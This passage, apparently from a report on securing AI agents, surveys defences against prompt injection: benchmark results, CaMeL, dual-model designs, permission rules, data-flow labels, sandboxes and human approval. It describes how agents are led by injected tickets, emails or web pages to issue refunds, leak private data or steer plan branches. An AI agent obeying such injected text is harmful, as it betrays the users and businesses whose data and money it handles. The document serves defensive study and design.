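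Mathematicians can prove that a method of addition is correct, though, because it follows a rule that covers every case. A model trained to ignore injected instructions has learned a tendency from examples, and nobody has a method for checking how it will respond to every possible text. So the argument is strong support for the claim that no one can currently guarantee a model's resistance, but weaker support for the claim that no one ever will, especially since the first step applies only to current models. A future model might keep instructions and data separate throughout its processing, which would take more than the two input fields that failed to protect GPT-3.

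### How much newer models resist

A company may not need a guarantee. It already accepts that employees sometimes fall for fraudulent emails, and it would accept a similar risk from a useful enough agent. If newer models resist nearly all attacks, the remaining danger could be tolerable for many purposes even if David C is right in principle.

Suppliers' recent results, published in system cards that describe a model's safety tests, support this view to some extent. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the best result to that date on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports an improvement over Sonnet 4.6, particularly in resistance to injection, based partly on a new benchmark. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol had scored 99.99%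 for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect injection.

The indirect figure is the relevant one for the shop's support assistant, because attackers reach it by writing tickets. If the scores are the shares of attacks that the model resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. A supplier that reported only a combined score could hide that difference.

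How often attacks succeed can depend as much on the agent's environment as on its model. VentureBeat described results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempted attacks succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the same model used extended reasoning and operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

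The memory attacks by Zhang and colleagues are another reason for caution. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, both 2026 models, resisted the crude emails but not those written by a model trained for the purpose. Tests of older defences showed the same pattern, though later models may do better.

System cards now normally cover prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on it, as does Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. For a company choosing a model, the most useful results are those for a setting like its own and an attacker who can try many times.

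### How small success rates add up

Suppose each malicious ticket has a 1% chance of fooling the support assistant, and suppose the attempts are independent, so that one failure tells the attacker nothing about the next attempt. The chance that at least one of *n* tickets succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

That gives the attacker a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten tickets, about 50% in 69, 63.4% in 100 and 99.3% in 500.

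The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of very strong attacks on this late-2025 model in Gray Swan's benchmark, for one, ten and 100 attempts. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
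| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success for 100. The likely reason is that targets differ in difficulty, so the attacker succeeds on the easy ones early and gains little from further attempts on the hard ones. For example, an attack might have a 10% chance of working on ten tasks out of 100 and no chance on the other 90. The average success rate would be 1%, but after 100 attempts on every task, the attacker would succeed on about ten tasks, far fewer than the 63 that the formula predicts.

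Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure will improve, and *AutoDojo* shows that a few rounds of feedback can be enough. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it on other tickets and perhaps on other companies that run the same model. But a long series of failed attempts gives the shop's staff more chances to notice. A success rate for one attempt reflects none of this, so a company cannot use the formula to forecast its losses.

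Measured attack success rates for repeated attempts are more informative, and they were still high for models released in the past 13 months or so. Opus 4.5 outperformed its rivals, some of which had rates as high as 92% on the same benchmark. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

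## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Detectors, warnings and special training are meant to stop a model from obeying injected instructions. Another approach accepts that the model will sometimes obey and uses ordinary software to limit what happens next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base six design patterns on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", meaning actions that harm the system or anything around it. The agent's answers can also cause harm, by leaking private data through a link or misleading the reader.

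The online shop's support assistant breaks this principle on every ticket, because the same model reads the customer's message and chooses the next tool call. Each pattern separates these two steps in some way and makes the agent less flexible.

### Fixed lists and deleted requests

In the **action-selector** pattern, a model translates a request into one of several actions that developers wrote in advance, and it never receives the results. A customer service chatbot, for example, might only be able to link customers to their last order or to the page for changing a password. Text in emails, databases and web pages can't redirect the model because the model never receives it. The user can still influence the choice, but only among actions that are safe for anyone to choose.

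The shop could adapt this for tickets. A model would read each ticket and pick one of three actions: send the delivery date, send the returns policy or pass the ticket to an employee. Ordinary code would look up the order of the customer who opened the ticket and fill in a standard reply. An injected ticket could at worst produce the wrong standard reply. But the shop would lose replies tailored to the question, and employees would have to handle every request the developers had not foreseen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed list of actions would remove most of the benefit of using a language model in an assistant that organises computer files.

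The **context-minimisation** pattern removes a user's words from the prompt once they are no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. A model turns the message into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query results. The customer's text can influence the query but not the wording of the reply. However, the reply can't address anything the query left out.

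Deleting the message works only if no part of the attack survives in what the model keeps. In a medical chatbot, for example, the model's own summary of a patient's symptoms could carry an injection, perhaps in characters invisible to a doctor. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the summary as well, or forcing it into a format with no free text.

### Plans made before reading

In the **plan-then-execute** pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the harness runs only those calls. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the plan is to read the calendar and then email John Doe. A malicious calendar entry cannot add another call or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

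Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to tell the customer in ticket 4182 when their order will arrive. The assistant plans to open the ticket, look up the order and reply to the customer. An injected instruction to issue a refund has no effect, because the plan has no refund step. But the order number comes from the ticket, so an attacker could enter another customer's order number and receive that person's delivery details. The rigid plan can also fail honest customers, because the assistant still sends a delivery date if the ticket reports that the parcel arrived broken.

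A plan can also permit more than the user intended. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan allows it only to find and move files. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

The **map-reduce** pattern restricts what can pass from untrusted text to the next step. The software runs a separate model, without dangerous tools, on each document and accepts only a limited answer, such as a number, a category, or a yes or no. Ordinary code, or another model that receives only these answers, combines them and acts. For example, to collect a month's invoices for the accounts department, the software could use a separate model to classify each file as an invoice or not. A malicious file could be misclassified as an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same result by writing a fake invoice. The malicious file could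 not affect how the system treats any other file.

The shop could sort a morning's 200 tickets by topic and urgency this way. An injection in one ticket might move that ticket to the top of the queue, but it could not change the other 199 or send an email. The pattern does not work for tasks that need free text, such as drafting a reply.

### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way to handle free text with two models and a piece of ordinary software called the controller. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

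1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name VAR1, without showing the text to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as VAR2.
3. The privileged model outputs a message to the user that contains the name VAR2. The controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the message.

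An instruction hidden in the email may take over the quarantined model, but that model has no tools to misuse. The privileged model, which has tools, sees only the names of the variables. Willison allowed one exception, which is that the privileged model may read an answer if software has checked that it is one of a fixed set of categories. Map-reduce has much the same restriction.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. An attacker who hijacks a summary could also use it to persuade the user to copy private data into the attacker's website.

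### How CaMeL works

Two years later, Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) identified another weakness. Willison describes its example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one. The privileged model, which never reads the injection, then sends the document to the attacker.

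DeepMind's remedy is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. It follows the **code-then-execute** pattern, in which a model writes a complete program for the task before any untrusted text arrives. Its capabilities are related to those that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy, since they attach permissions to individual items instead of to a whole program. With the request about ticket 4182, CaMeL would work as follows:

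1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program opens the ticket, extracts the order number, looks up the order, drafts a reply and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, opens the ticket. It tags the text with its source and with who may read it.
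3. The interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which returns a value of a set type, in this case an order number.
4. Each new value inherits the tags of the values that went into it. The order number therefore counts as untrusted, and the draft reply has the same restrictions on readers as the order record.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies rules that somebody has written in advance. The rules check the tags, and the interpreter can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

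If the ticket gives another customer's order number, the program still fetches that customer's order. But the tags on the record, and therefore on the draft, allow only that customer to read it. A rule that compares the tags with the recipient's address would stop the email, which plan-then-execute alone would have sent. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change a value but cannot give the planning model instructions.

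The quarantined model's task is easier than the planning model's, so a company could run a small model for it on its own machines. The supplier of the planning model would then never see the tickets. The main burden is writing the rules and keeping them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, was "deeply nervous" about asking ordinary users to do this.

### Utility and security on AgentDojo

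*Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that two injections succeeded in the developers' evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document, which the developers had excluded from CaMeL's threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which AgentDojo's automatic check counted as a success for the attacker. That degree of protection seems worth the loss of seven percentage points in task completion.

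Other researchers have since measured much larger drawbacks to CaMeL. Garby and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, includes a rerun on the whole benchmark. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies injections by their properties and uses the classification to generate new test cases.

| Test | CaMeL's utility | Utility for comparison | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
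|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers, AgentDojo | 77% | 84% with no defence | 2 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks with GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 66.7% for CaMeL with its rules switched off | 0 of 231 |
| *SecureClaw*, AgentDojo | 29.9% | 60.8% for SecureClaw | 0 of 629 |
| *The Devil is in the Context*, new cases | 27.5% | 90% with a filter called PromptArmor | 2.5% |

The results are consistent on security but not on utility. The comparison by Garby and colleagues is the most informative because they ran the same system with and without its rules. The rules seem to account for most of the loss in utility, although the test had only 16 tasks, each run three times, and the margin of error on each figure is more than 20 points. TypeGuard, a separate system with similar rules, completed 15 of 21 tasks with the rules off and eight with them on. Its developers argue that many of the benchmark's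 tasks need data to move in ways that no secure rule would allow. If they are right, better engineering could recover only part of the loss.

A company considering CaMeL can't count on losing only seven points, though these reruns don't prove the original figure wrong. They used different models and had to adapt CaMeL's code. Two of the three teams were also comparing CaMeL with their own systems, so those teams had little reason to tune it.

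The fixed plan reduces task completion even without rules. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested multi-agent systems on 112 industrial maintenance tasks with CaMeL's rules switched off. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some failures occurred because the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers easily fixed this by adding a description of the output format to every tool.

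The benefit can be hard to see in tests of the newest models. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 with no defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in a large public competition. A fixed plan is still useful because it limits the available actions no matter how persuasive the injected text is.

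### Protecting actions and protecting values

A fixed plan protects the choice of actions but not the values that pass through them, such as an address, an amount of money or the text of a summary.

Garby and colleagues worked out how much each form of protection contributes in AgentDojo's banking tasks, which give 144 combinations of user task and attack. In 97 of them (67%), the attack needs a tool call the plan would never contain. For example, an attacker may want a payment when the user asked only for a summary of recent transactions. The fixed plan defeats these attacks without any rules about data. In the other 47, the plan already includes the call the attacker wants, so changing a value in that call may be enough. The system then depends on its data rules, or on the quarantined model not being fooled.

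Attacks rarely fooled the quarantined models in this test, even with the rules off. Three of 141 attack runs in the smaller group succeeded against MiMo-v2.5, and none succeeded against GPT-5.2. The benchmark therefore barely tested the rules, and their perfect score is weak evidence of how they would perform against a more skilled attacker.

Two attacks succeeded in the larger group, where the plan alone should have been enough to stop them. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that matched each instruction in the file to a tool. This was in effect a new agent loop, so whoever wrote the file could again choose the actions. Turning on the rules blocked this attack.

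Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, failed in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. Both failures involved a similar task, in which the user had asked it to pay whatever a file specified and an attacker had replaced the file. Unlike CaMeL, Randori lets its plan approve particular untrusted values in advance, which helped it complete more tasks but also allowed these payments. When an agent has to follow a document, tags can show where the document came from but not whether its contents are trustworthy.

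In their ten case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concede many weaknesses of this kind:

- An **email assistant** with a fixed plan could, when replying to an attacker, search for additional private information and hide it in the reply in invisible characters.
- An assistant that **screens CVs** with two models could report that a candidate has more years of experience than they do.
- A chatbot that answers questions about **medicines** by highlighting parts of the official leaflet could leave out a warning about who should not take the drug.
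- A **coding agent** that sees outside documentation only as a list of function names would be much harder to attack. But Willison doubts that even a limit of 30 characters per name is safe, because a name can itself suggest an action.

Some of these attacks gain the attacker little more than ordinary lying would. A candidate can already exaggerate on a CV, and the design at least prevents one CV from changing how the system treats the others. The email attack is more serious because it leaks data the attacker had no access to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns because no single pattern is likely to be enough.

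False summaries are the hardest of these problems for the shop. An injected ticket could make the quarantined model report that a manager has already approved a refund, and the employee who reads the summary might pay it. CaMeL's tags would show that the summary came from a customer's ticket, but the design doesn't check whether it is accurate. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output as one of three gaps to close before companies use the system. The others are CaMeL's trust in the user's initial request, which may include text pasted from elsewhere, and side channels, which reveal information indirectly.

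### Leaks in the tracking

CaMeL also relies on its interpreter to track values correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it does not. For example, a program might mark a customer as wealthy and then remove the mark if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the removal, so the interpreter never connects the mark with the balance. It treats the mark as public, even though the mark reveals that the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL could lose track of untrusted text when a program inserted it into longer text.

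CaMeL can also leak data when it retries a failed program, because the software that controls retries is outside the part of the system that CaMeL tracks. Whether a rule blocks an attempt can depend on secret data. One blocked attempt reveals very little, but a long series of attempts could reveal an entire secret.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, also concludes that tags that track data but not which branch the program takes are insufficient for some programs. CaMeL has a strict mode that is meant to close this gap, but the analysis did not cover it. These leaks are probably harder to exploit than an ordinary injection, because an attacker who can write only a ticket would need the planning model to produce a program with the right flaw. Still, they make an unverified interpreter a weak basis for an absolute guarantee.

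A more practical problem appears when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL without rules. An orchestrator got details of job applicants from a database agent, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. It passed through the database agent and the orchestrator as data and changed neither agent's plan. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

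Putting CaMeL in both the shop's summarising agent and its refund agent would therefore not be enough. The researchers' solution sends instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planning model reads only the instructions. In their tests on five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and none with the separate channels.

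### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Many useful tasks have steps that no one could list beforehand, which is a problem for any design that relies on a fixed plan. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo hides this problem because only six of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. A defence can therefore score well simply by forcing the agent to keep to its initial plan.

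Their alternative benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks that take 7.1 steps on average, about twice the average for AgentDojo's. Every task requires the agent to adjust its plan and follow a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan lost much of their utility on these tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw the same weakness in their tests, where most of CaMeL's failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data.

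This objection applies to the shop. System-level defences need a clear specification of what the agent should do, according to *AutoDojo*, and the shop's instruction to "deal with the newest ticket" does not provide one.

One response is to plan for many possibilities at once. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of CaMeL's developers, tried this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* with agents that operate a computer through its screen, where almost anything might appear next. The planning model writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects. At each step, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers a question from the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans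 in AgentDojo.

The method preserved up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. This is better than the objection would suggest, but it counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. A company could use the higher figure only if it could reliably recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones did no damage.

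When a plan contains branches, an attacker who cannot add an action may still be able to choose which of the planned actions runs. Foerster and colleagues call this attack branch steering. In their tests, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to an attacker's website, because the plan included a branch for dismissing such notices. They added checks that compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code or used other models for a second opinion, but some versions of the attack still worked.

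A branching plan is more promising for the shop, whose tickets are more predictable than a computer screen. The quarantined model could sort each ticket into a category such as delivery, return or complaint, and the plan could include steps for each category and send all other tickets to an employee. Because the customer's words would then influence which branch runs, the shop would have to make every branch safe for an attacker to choose. For example, a branch could safely send the delivery date to the person who placed the order, but it could not safely pay a refund just because the customer requested one.

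Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply to the objection by recommending agents built for particular applications, because they doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current language models. They argue that the sequence of actions in an email and calendar assistant should rarely depend on what an outsider has written, so a sufficiently flexible plan would make the assistant only slightly less useful. Their argument is plausible for routine work but doesn't cover the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn.

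### Use in products

Simple versions of these patterns are probably common. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used structured workflows, which resemble plan-then-execute if software enforces the sequence.

The best-documented use of the newer ideas is in Google's Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes. The critic sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, and it rejects actions that do not serve the user's goal. Willison's two-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the critic. Google Cloud describes it as part of the protection for Chrome's auto browse feature.

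In Chrome's design, unlike CaMeL's, the model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, and Parker acknowledges that this makes it "inherently vulnerable" to indirect injection. The agent can therefore respond to whatever it finds on a page, which CaMeL's planning model cannot do. The critic, also a language model, has to judge whether an action fits the user's goal. An attacker can't address the critic directly through a web page but might still get a harmful action past it if the action looks relevant to the task. Google's design isolates one model from untrusted text but lacks the fixed plan that gives CaMeL its strongest protection. Parker reports no attack success rates to show how well this compromise works.

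## Permissions, data-flow rules, sandboxes and human approval

CaMeL and most of the six design patterns require a company to build its agent in a particular way. A company can also add controls to an agent already in service by limiting what its tools may do, restricting where data may go, running the agent in a closed environment or having a person approve risky actions. Each of these controls fails to stop some attacks.

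### Least privilege and separate identities

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its job. The online shop's support assistant needs to read tickets and orders and send email, but it doesn't need to delete orders or open payroll files. If the developers never give it a tool for deleting orders, no ticket can make it delete one.

Permissions belong to an identity, meaning the account a program uses to log in to other systems. If the assistant uses an employee's account, it can do everything that employee can do. If it shares a key with other agents, as some agents did at most companies in VentureBeat's poll, it has their permissions too. If it has its own identity, the shop can give it narrower permissions than the employees who use it, and can revoke those permissions without locking anyone else out.

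None of this stops an attack that uses permissions the assistant needs, such as one that makes it send one customer's order details to another customer.

### Rules for each call

One defence is to narrow an agent's permissions for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. The software blocks any call that no rule allows and, by default, returns an explanation to the model so that the agent can continue the user's task.

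Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them from what the user asked for and proposes changes as the agent gathers information. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to answer ticket 4182. Once the assistant has opened the ticket, the model can tighten the mail rule so that the assistant can email only that customer. But the model is now reading text the customer wrote, and an injected instruction in that text might cause it to allow the refund tool.

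Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that works out by logic whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules allow and A(P′) the set that the new rules allow, Progent applies the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. A ticket with injected instructions may fool the model that writes the rules, but it cannot add a new permission without that approval.

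On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and maintained utility. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues obtained both results with a setting that approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed little to these figures. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first set of rules, which the model wrote before it read anything untrusted. Those rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%.

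Such rules have several limits. An attack can succeed while staying within what the task permits, for instance by persuading an agent to book the attacker's hotel from a list of genuine ones. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope and removed two of them from AgentDojo. Progent also doesn't check the text an agent shows its user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that any guarantee depends on the rules being correct and complete. On ASB, most successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

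*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach but asks the user to confirm the rules once, before the agent calls its first tool. The user also decides on any call that the rules neither allow nor forbid. Across five models, ClawGuard stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, although those models already resisted at least 92.78% of the attacks in this and two similar benchmarks. Poisoned tool descriptions were harder to stop. On MCPTox, a benchmark of such attacks, ClawGuard raised the share that failed from 62.1% to 89.5%.

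### Labels that follow the data

Progent can check an email's recipient, but it doesn't track where the email's text came from. Data-flow rules track this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels. A secrecy label lists who may read the data, and a trust label records whether an outsider could have influenced it.

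Like CaMeL's tags, the labels spread from inputs to outputs. If any input is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read every input may read the result. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks two rules:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the choice of that action.
- The agent may send data only to people whom the secrecy label lists.

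An example in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how a label blocks an email. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered messages. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures, so its permitted readers are Alex and Priya. Another is from Marco, who would like to know the figures but has no right to see them yet. Its permitted readers are Alex and Marco. The agent reads both messages and drafts a reply to Marco. The software works out who may read the draft:

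{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not in the resulting set, so the agent can't send him the reply on its own. If Priya had copied Marco into her message, the set would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply.

Nobody attacked the agent in this example, so the rule catches honest mistakes as well as attacks. But the software checks only the labels, not whether the draft contains any sales figures, so it would also hold back a reply that merely thanked Marco for his message.

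Trust labels also tend to restrict too much. Once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it outputs counts as untrusted, and the first rule would block almost every useful action. FIDES reduces the problem by storing such text under a variable name, as in Willison's two-model pattern, but only when reading it would make the labels more restrictive. A second model without tools can then extract an answer from the text in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a company might let it influence an action while refusing to let free text do so. This compromise is sensible for checking whether a ticket mentions a delivery, but poor for deciding whether the customer deserves a refund, because an attacker could get the refund by changing that one answer.

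FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when its rules were enforced. It also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Hiding text in variables without enforcing the rules let practical attacks through.

Some systems require only one of the two rules. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies labels to the command line that an agent uses, explains that data can then go to someone the label doesn't list, but only if no untrusted text could have caused the transfer. For example, Alex could deliberately share the figures with Marco, but an injected email could not make the agent share them.

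Like CaMeL, FIDES can leak private data indirectly, for instance to an attacker who can observe which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid most tool calls once the agent had read anything secret.

Wrong labels are a more ordinary danger. FIDES is an experimental feature in Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that a tool the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public. A default can also be wrong for a particular business. In a separate project with GitHub, Microsoft labelled everything from private code repositories as trusted. The shop's ticket queue is also private, but strangers write its contents, so a developer who labelled it as trusted for being private would repeat the mistake behind the Agentforce flaw.

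### Sandboxes and outbound network limits

If an injected instruction makes a coding agent delete a folder, a sandbox limits the damage to files inside the sandbox. An outbound network limit restricts the agent to a list of permitted addresses, so it can't send data directly to an attacker's server. ClawGuard, for instance, checks file paths and network destinations as well as tools.

A company can also isolate tools from one another, so that a malicious one cannot interfere with the rest. *IsolateGPT* showed that this is feasible. In about three quarters of its test cases, isolation increased response time by less than 30%, though the delay grew as the agent used more tools.

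These controls can't block a channel that the agent needs for its work. The support assistant could run in a perfect sandbox and still email a customer's address to a stranger, because the shop has to let it send email. Microsoft gives the example of an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server, which Willison also used to illustrate the lethal trifecta. An outsider's report in a public code repository can make the agent copy information from a private one into a public comment. Both repositories are on GitHub, so a network limit that lets the agent reach GitHub would not prevent the leak. A data-flow rule could prevent it by blocking the agent from posting in public once it has read both untrusted and private text.

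EchoLeak similarly used an allowed channel, with an approved Microsoft service forwarding a request to the attacker. A list of permitted addresses is therefore only as safe as the least secure service on it. Anyone drawing up such a list needs to check whether outsiders can read what the agent sends to each address or have it forwarded to them.

### Human approval

Approval works best when the reviewer can see exactly what will happen and requests are rare. In Progent's tests, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every proposed expansion of them. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check. However, Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted payments or accept a malicious address, and a busy, ordinary employee may do worse.

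Frequent approval requests make people careless. Microsoft writes that approval of every consequential action "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and removes the autonomy that makes agents useful. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, name approval fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's suggestion, as the typical weaknesses of agents that a person supervises. Both sources offer warnings rather than measurements, but arithmetic makes the warnings plausible. If the shop's staff review 200 replies a day, five days a week, and one reply a week is harmful, then 999 of every 1,000 requests should be approved.

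The tests with automatic approval imitate a user who accepts everything, so they give some idea of how much habitual clicking weakens the defence. Progent still kept the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 1.0%, and success rose only slightly when Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of attack designed to get harmful rules approved. With such a user, though, Progent is in effect a model-reliant defence, because nothing else blocks an attack that fools the model proposing the rules.

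Attackers can also deceive a careful reviewer, a risk that Costa and colleagues mention as social engineering. A request to approve an email to the customer in ticket 4182 looks correct even if the email contains another customer's address, and the reviewer may see only the first line. Microsoft suggests that approval requests show where untrusted data came from and who would gain access to private data. Its Agent Framework does this only in part. The request names the tool and the label that caused the block, but Microsoft calls these approvals coarse and is asking developers for better ways to explain them.

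Data-flow rules can make human approval more useful by reducing the number of requests. If the software requests approval only when a message would reach someone who could not already read its contents, the reviewer has to decide specifically whether that person should see them.

### Two agents with different tools

A company can also apply least privilege by splitting an agent in two, so that the part that reads outside text can't act on it. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested this in March using attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge whose participants had submitted 461,640 attempts to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Removing failures and duplicates left 22,899 attacks, of which 649 (2.83%) succeeded against a single OpenClaw agent using GPT-5-mini.

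They then tried the same 649 attacks on three other designs. In the first, the single agent kept its mail tool but had to turn each email into a structured message with fixed fields for sender, subject, summary and action items. In the second, a reader agent summarised the email for an actor agent, which could send mail but never received the original. The third design combined the two.

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
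|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Structured messages alone | 92 | 14.18% |
| Isolation alone | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

Isolation clearly accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks. The difference between two successes and none is too small to show that structured messages add anything once the agents are separate. The first row shows 100% because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked. A model's output can vary from run to run, so some of the 649 might have failed on a second run even with no defence.

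Cheng and Tsao's data don't support their conclusion that the combined design holds "regardless of how convincing any individual injection payload is". The reader agent has no mail tool, so no email can make it send a message. The actor agent does have one, and it works from the reader's summaries, which still contained injected content in 63.7% of cases. A program checked the summaries for suspicious patterns, but the researchers let them all through to measure how often injected content got through. The actor did not follow the injected content it read. The zero result therefore depends partly on one model's behaviour, and a different model or a better-written attack might change it.

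### Why old attacks cannot prove a new design safe

The challenge participants wrote their attacks for a single assistant that read an email and could send one, so they had no reason to write text that would persuade a second agent after being summarized. The attacks were therefore only a static test of the new design.

With no successes in 649 attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/649, or 0.46%. That limit applies only to further attacks drawn from the same pool. It doesn't cover an attacker who knows the new design and looks for the kind of email that the reader agent summarises faithfully and the actor agent treats as a normal request. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not test such attacks. They also don't report how many legitimate tasks the divided agent completed.

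### An adaptive test of Progent

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026), Narisetty, Kore and colleagues complained that researchers had judged most system-level defences by static tests, as they had the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later attacked. Narisetty's team then tested Progent themselves.

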